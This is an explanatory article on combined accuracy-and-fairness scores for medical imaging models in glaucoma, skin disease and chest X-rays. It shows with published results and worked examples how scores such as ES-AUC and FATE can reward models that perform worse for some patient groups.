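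## Glaucoma and skin disease: scores that combine accuracy and fairness

When a study reports accuracy and fairness separately, readers have to decide how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Researchers working on glaucoma and skin disease have proposed scores that combine the two, so that a single number can rank the models. A serious flaw in these scores is that a model can rise in the ranking because it got worse for the patients for whom it had worked best, and published results include examples. Two other approaches compare each new model with the one it would replace, which rules out many of these cases.

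### Equity-scaled AUC

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve and is the world's leading cause of irreversible blindness. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Harvard Glaucoma Fairness*, released retinal scans from 3,300 people, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White patients. They objected that equalised odds and demographic parity can rate a model as perfectly fair when it is equally bad for everyone. Their alternative is the equity-scaled AUC (AUC is another name for AUROC):

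ES-AUC = overall AUROC / (1 + Σ |overall AUROC − AUROC of group i|).

If every group has the same AUROC as the whole population, the sum is zero and the score equals the overall AUROC. Any difference lowers the score.

Luo and colleagues introduced the score together with a training method, fair identity normalisation (FIN). FIN rescales the image features just before the network's final layer, using a mean and spread it learns separately for each group. The table shows results on 900 test patients, grouped first by race and then by ethnicity.

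| Groups | AUROC | Ordinary model | With FIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Asian | 0.880 | 0.880 |
| | Black | 0.795 | 0.822 |
| | White | 0.863 | 0.863 |
| | Overall | 0.850 | 0.861 |
| | **ES-AUC** | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Ethnicity | Non-Hispanic | 0.845 | 0.868 |
| | Hispanic | 0.958 | 0.847 |
| | Overall | 0.847 | 0.868 |
| | **ES-AUC** | 0.761 | 0.850 |

The result for race is an improvement, because Black patients gained and no other group lost. However, the equalised-odds gap did not shrink. It went from 13.9 points to 15.2, a change within the variation between runs. AUROC and equalised odds measure different things, so a model can get better at ranking Black patients while a shared threshold still produces unequal errors. Luo and colleagues instead treat such disagreements between measures as a weakness of the older ones.

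For ethnicity, ES-AUC rose by almost nine points even though the AUROC for Hispanic patients fell by eleven. If their AUROC had stayed at 0.958 and the other figures had still improved, ES-AUC would have reached only 0.795. More than half of the apparent gain therefore came from worse results for Hispanic patients. Luo and colleagues describe the new Hispanic AUROC as comparable to the old one.

The loss could be due to chance. Hispanic people make up 2.6% of the collection, and the published figures fit a test group with 72 possible pairs of an ill and a healthy patient, which is the number that eight ill and nine healthy people would give. But the formula gives this group as much weight as all the non-Hispanic patients combined. When Luo and colleagues compared patients by marital status, a small group raised the score instead. ES-AUC rose from 0.629 to 0.790, mostly because results improved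 for legally separated people, who make up 1.2% of the collection.

#### Why the score can rise when patients lose

Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.90 in group A, 0.80 in group B and 0.85 overall. Its ES-AUC is 0.85 / (1 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.773. A second model with an AUROC of 0.78 in both groups and overall has an ES-AUC of 0.78, so it ranks higher even though it performs worse in both groups.

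This doesn't depend on an unlucky choice of numbers. Write a for the AUROC of the better-served group and b for that of the worse-served one, and assume that the overall AUROC is their average. (In real data it also depends on comparisons between patients from different groups.) Then

ES-AUC = ½(a + b) / (1 + a − b),

and a little calculus shows that lowering a raises the score whenever b is above 0.5. In other words, as long as the model beats random guessing in the worse-served group, it can improve its score by doing worse in the other. Raising a has the opposite effect. If group A's AUROC goes up from 0.90 to 0.95 and group B's stays the same, the score drops from 0.773 to 0.761.

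The measure does reward raising the weaker group's result more than lowering the stronger group's. Starting from 0.90 for group A and 0.80 for group B, adding a point to group B raises the score by about 1.2 points, while taking a point from group A raises it by only about 0.25. A useless classifier scores only 0.5. Problems arise when a method can lower group A's results much more easily than it can raise group B's, which seems to have happened with the heavy penalties on chest X-rays.

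Researchers still use ES-AUC. *FairEnc* (2026), which presents a glaucoma model that combines images with clinical notes, reports it alongside the AUROC of every group and of the worst-served group. This is sensible because readers can check which groups gained.

### FATE, a score based on relative change

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *FairAdaBN*, proposed a different score for skin disease, called fairness-accuracy trade-off efficiency (FATE). It compares a debiased model with the ordinary one:

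FATE = (change in accuracy / original accuracy) − λ × (change in gap / original gap).

The gap can be the difference between groups in sensitivity, in specificity, or in both error rates together. The weight λ sets how much fairness counts, and Xu and colleagues set it to 1. They take a negative score to mean that the debiasing was not worthwhile.

Their training method resembles FIN. It gives a network separate normalisation settings for each group but shares everything else, and penalises differences in how often the groups receive each diagnosis. As with FIN, a hospital has to give the model each new patient's group. The table shows results on two collections of skin images, averaged over three runs.

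| Collection | Measure | Ordinary model | FairAdaBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick-17k, by skin tone | Accuracy | 87.5% | 84.7% |
| | Sensitivity | 80.2% | 75.7% |
| | Sensitivity gap | 10.4 points | 7.7 |
| | Specificity gap | 1.0 points | 0.5 |
| ISIC 2019, by sex | Accuracy | 92.5% | 89.1% |
| | Sensitivity | 82.9% | 74.8% |
| | Sensitivity gap | 6.1 points | 4.9 |
| | Specificity gap | 0.9 points | 0.7 |

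FairAdaBN had the highest FATE of the methods compared on Fitzpatrick-17k. Its best score, 0.49, was for the specificity gap, which shrank by half a point (52% in relative terms) while accuracy fell by 2.8 points (3%). Because FATE uses relative changes, the half-point reduction in the gap raised the score far more than the 2.8-point loss of accuracy lowered it.

On ISIC 2019, FATE for the sensitivity gap was 0.17, which is supposed to indicate a worthwhile trade. But sensitivity fell by eight points while the gap narrowed by little more than one, so the model probably missed more disease in both sexes. FATE barely reflects the drop in sensitivity because it uses overall accuracy. Xu and colleagues don't report sensitivity for each sex, so readers can't check directly whether both groups did worse.

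Dividing by the original gap also makes the score erratic when that gap is small. One competing method widened the specificity gap on ISIC 2019 from 0.9 to 2.8 points and received a FATE of −2.38.

The made-up example of 2,000 patients shows how badly the ranking can go wrong. The original classifier was 89% accurate, with a sensitivity gap of 20 points. All three alternatives close the gap completely, so each gets a full point for fairness and only accuracy separates them:

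- Calling everyone healthy scores 1.01.
- Lowering group A's sensitivity to match group B's scores 0.99.
- Raising group B's sensitivity to match group A's scores 0.96.

For a doctor, this order is backwards. Changing λ wouldn't help, because it would alter all three scores by the same amount.

Xu and colleagues advise against using FATE without separate measures of accuracy and fairness. The same advice applies to fair-F1, the score from work on accurate fairness, because a useless classifier can also score highly on it. Researchers keep introducing scores that combine accuracy and fairness. For example, *DFCA*, a method that separates skin tone from signs of disease, comes with its own.

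### Equal accuracy as the goal

A more direct approach is to train a model to be equally accurate in every group. In *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measure fairness by the largest accuracy gap, which is the highest group accuracy minus the lowest.

A network can't learn from this gap directly, because most small changes to the network leave the number of correct diagnoses unchanged. Gu and colleagues therefore replace accuracy with the average probability that the model assigns to the correct diagnosis. Their penalty raises this probability for the worst-served group and lowers it for the best-served group, so the method levels down by design.

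They adapted Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose vision-language model, to glaucoma using a set of 10,000 retinal images, 2,000 of which they kept for testing. Their preferred method gives smaller groups more weight and leaves out the penalty. The table shows accuracy by ethnicity.

| Training | Non-Hispanic | Hispanic | Unknown | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 53.4% | 56.6% | 52.8% | 3.8 points |
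| More weight for smaller groups | 53.1% | 53.9% | 52.8% | 1.2 |
| Accuracy-gap penalty (λ = 0.5) | 53.5% | 57.9% | 51.9% | 6.0 |

Gu and colleagues report that the extra weight reduced disparities by 69%. The gap narrowed because accuracy fell for Hispanic patients, who had been diagnosed most accurately. No other group's accuracy improved. The percentages imply that the test set had 76 Hispanic patients and that the number diagnosed correctly fell from 43 to 41, so the 69% reduction depends on two patients' diagnoses.

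At its middle setting, the penalty designed to shrink the gap widened it to 6.0 points, while weaker and stronger settings both reduced it to about 2 points. Gu and colleagues suggest that the middle setting over-corrected for Hispanic patients. Chance is a simpler explanation, since accuracy measured on 76 patients has a standard error of almost six points and each figure comes from a single training run. All of the models also performed poorly. Accuracy was 50.2% before fine-tuning, which Gu and colleagues call near-random, and fine-tuning added only about three points.

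#### Whether equal accuracy suits diagnosis better than equalised odds

Gu and colleagues argue that equalised odds is too weak for medicine because it allows large differences in accuracy. In their example, a model has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity in both groups but is 70% accurate in one and 90% accurate in the other. This is impossible. If p is the prevalence in a group, then

accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity,

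so a model with 80% for both is 80% accurate at any prevalence.

A model that satisfies equalised odds can still be more accurate for one group than another, but only if prevalence differs between the groups and sensitivity differs from specificity. Suppose a model has 95% sensitivity and 60% specificity in both groups, and prevalence is 10% in the first and 50% in the second. Its accuracy is 63.5% in the first group and 77.5% in the second. Yet an ill patient has the same chance of detection in either group, and a healthy patient has the same chance of a false alarm. Accuracy is lower in the first group because a larger share of its patients are healthy, and the model misclassifies healthy patients more often than ill ones.

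A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still miss far more ill patients in one of them. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. In group A, the model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so it classifies 900 patients correctly. In group B, it classifies everyone as healthy, which is also correct for 900 patients. The largest accuracy gap is zero, although the model detects 90 ill patients in group A and none in group B.

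Changing the mix of ill and healthy patients can change the accuracy gap, contrary to another claim by Gu and colleagues. Suppose sensitivity and specificity are 90% and 70% in one group, and 70% and 90% in the other. If half of each group is ill, accuracy is 80% in both. If a tenth of each is ill, accuracy is 72% in the first and 88% in the second. The gaps in sensitivity and specificity are 20 points in both cases.

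The best argument for equal accuracy is that doctors and patients readily understand it, but they can also understand how often a model misses the disease. Missed diagnoses matter more in screening for a condition that causes permanent blindness. *Fair-Eye Net* (2026), a system for glaucoma screening and follow-up, uses the gap in missed diagnoses as its main fairness measure and reports much smaller racial differences. A developer can still narrow that gap by levelling down.

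### Positive-sum fairness

Belhadj, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Positive-Sum Fairness*, try to separate harmful disparities from harmless ones. They compare each new model with a baseline, usually the model it would replace, and look for the best balance between two quantities: the gain in overall performance, and the gain of whichever group gained least,

min over groups k of [performance of new model in k − performance of baseline in k].

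In the strict version, neither overall performance nor any group's performance may fall. The gap between groups may widen as long as both conditions hold, but narrowing it is unacceptable if any group does worse than before.

They tested the idea on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, using 237,972 training images and 3,403 test images, with patients in five racial groups. The four findings were lung lesions, pneumonia, fluid around the lungs, and consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material). The baseline model received only the image. One alternative also received the patient's race, another predicted race as well as disease, and a third used adversarial training to remove signs of race.

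Giving the model the patient's race raised overall AUROC but widened the gap between groups. For lung lesions, no group did worse than under the baseline, so the model passed the positive-sum test although it appeared less fair by the usual measure. Removing signs of race narrowed the gap for lung lesions and consolidation, but for lung lesions at least one group did worse than under the baseline. Results for the model trained to predict race showed no consistent pattern.

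Belhadj and colleagues present these results only as plots, and some of the groups were small. They left out a group only if it had fewer than five patients with the finding or fewer than five without it. Small groups are a problem for a rule that depends on the least successful group. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one in all five groups, and chance makes each measured change equally likely to be positive or negative. Then 97% of the time, at least one group will appear to do worse under the new model. A practical version of the rule needs to allow for measurement error.

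#### What the baseline leaves out

Whether a model passes also depends on the baseline. A model with an AUROC of 0.78 for both groups fails against a baseline that scores 0.90 for one group and 0.80 for the other, but passes against one that scores 0.70 and 0.60. Belhadj and colleagues acknowledge this. They also warn that the approach could favour large groups, because improving the model for those groups raises overall performance the most. A developer could improve the model for group A in every new version, never improve it for group B, and pass each time. Belhadj and colleagues therefore recommend using the test together with other fairness measures.

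The strict version can also block a change that most people would welcome. In the dementia study by Ho and colleagues, the preferred method roughly halved missed dementia in African American and Hispanic participants, while false alarms rose by one point among White participants. The method passes on balanced accuracy, which did not fall for any group, but fails on specificity alone because of the added false alarms.

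### An audit with a limit on lost performance

In *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Franco, Mahlow and colleagues (2026) apply a different condition in an audit of image classifiers. They accept a debiased model only if it reduces the gap in AUROC between groups and lowers overall AUROC by no more than 0.02. They chose this limit before the analysis and describe it as a convention without clinical validation.

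The audit covered two conventional classifiers and two quantum ones simulated on ordinary computers. Each classifier was used to recognise malignant skin lesions, with patients grouped by skin type, and fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, with patients grouped by age. Franco and colleagues applied three debiasing methods to each classifier on each task: a penalty for unequal average scores, adversarial training, and both together. The gap narrowed in 17 of the 24 combinations, and 14 met both conditions.

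One of the combinations that failed had the smallest gap on skin images. It applied adversarial training to a quantum network, which cut the gap from 0.159 to 0.011 but lowered overall AUROC from 0.737 to 0.695. Another quantum classifier, trained with both methods, reduced its gap from 0.229 to 0.083 while its AUROC rose from 0.793 to 0.808.

The limit of 0.02 is tight for data this noisy. Franco and colleagues say they set it no lower than the variation between runs, but their tables show standard deviations of about 0.03 for the X-rays and 0.05 for the skin images. Some passes and failures may therefore be due to chance.

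A bigger weakness is that the rule is based only on overall AUROC, which may change little even when a small group's AUROC falls a great deal. In the Harvard data, overall AUROC rose by two points with FIN and the gap shrank from eleven points to two, but AUROC for Hispanic patients fell by eleven points. FIN would therefore pass this audit but fail the strict positive-sum test. Franco and colleagues recognise the problem and call for a stronger rule in which no group may lose more than the limit, but they had not calculated each group's AUROC after debiasing.

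The table applies both rules to made-up models that might replace an existing model with an AUROC of 0.90 in group A and 0.80 in group B. Overall AUROC is again the average of the two groups' AUROCs.

| AUROC (A, B) | Overall | ES-AUC | Strict positive-sum test | Audit's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.80 (original) | 0.85 | 0.773 | – | – |
| 0.78, 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.780 | Fails | Fails |
| 0.86, 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.808 | Fails | Passes |
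| 0.95, 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.761 | Passes | Fails |
| 0.90, 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.821 | Passes | Passes |

Both rules reject the model that is worse for everyone, which ES-AUC scores above the original. They differ on the models in the third and fourth rows. In the third, group A loses four points so that group B can gain two. Whether that trade is worthwhile is an ethical question that a formula can't settle. The fourth seems easier to judge, because refusing to improve diagnosis for group A would do nothing for group B. The audit's rule is therefore hard to defend there unless the two groups are competing for the same care.

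### Accuracy within each group instead of parity

In 2025, Sabuncu, Wang and Nguyen went further and argued that developers of diagnostic AI should aim for the highest accuracy within each group and stop treating parity between groups as the goal. This approach needs no baseline, and it avoids the main faults of the combined scores because a model can't get a better rating by becoming less accurate for one group.

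The proposal fits the evidence that some diseases are harder to detect in some groups. Belhadj and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, larger and more varied datasets may still not produce equal performance across groups.

A system can aim for the best result in each group without training a separate model on each group's data. Xu and colleagues tried separate models on Fitzpatrick-17k, and accuracy fell from 87.5% to 86.3%, probably because each model had fewer images to learn from. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise in which all groups share the part of the network that extracts features from an image, but each group has its own predictor. Another network then weights the predictors and determines whether to involve a doctor. The system needs patients' group labels only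 during training, and the researchers report better trade-offs between accuracy, fairness and doctors' workload than with methods that handle fairness and cooperation with doctors separately.

Replying to Sabuncu and colleagues, Tan and Benos (2025) agree that accuracy is essential but call for critical scrutiny of the wider ethical and practical consequences of diagnostic AI. There are also technical difficulties. Someone still has to choose between two groups when they must share one model, as in the minimax examples. "Accuracy" is also ambiguous, and one of its meanings, the share of correct diagnoses, is a poor guide when a disease is rare.

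The most practical objection is that nobody knows the highest accuracy possible for a group. In Franco and colleagues' audit, all four classifiers for detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays did badly for patients aged 40 and under before debiasing, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.65, compared with about 0.8 or more for older patients. EVA-X, a larger model built for chest X-rays, reached 0.945 in the same age group, its best result for any age. The low AUROCs therefore came from the classifiers or the image features they received, and the gap between age groups revealed the problem. Without the EVA-X result, a developer might have concluded that the fluid is simply harder to see in younger patients.
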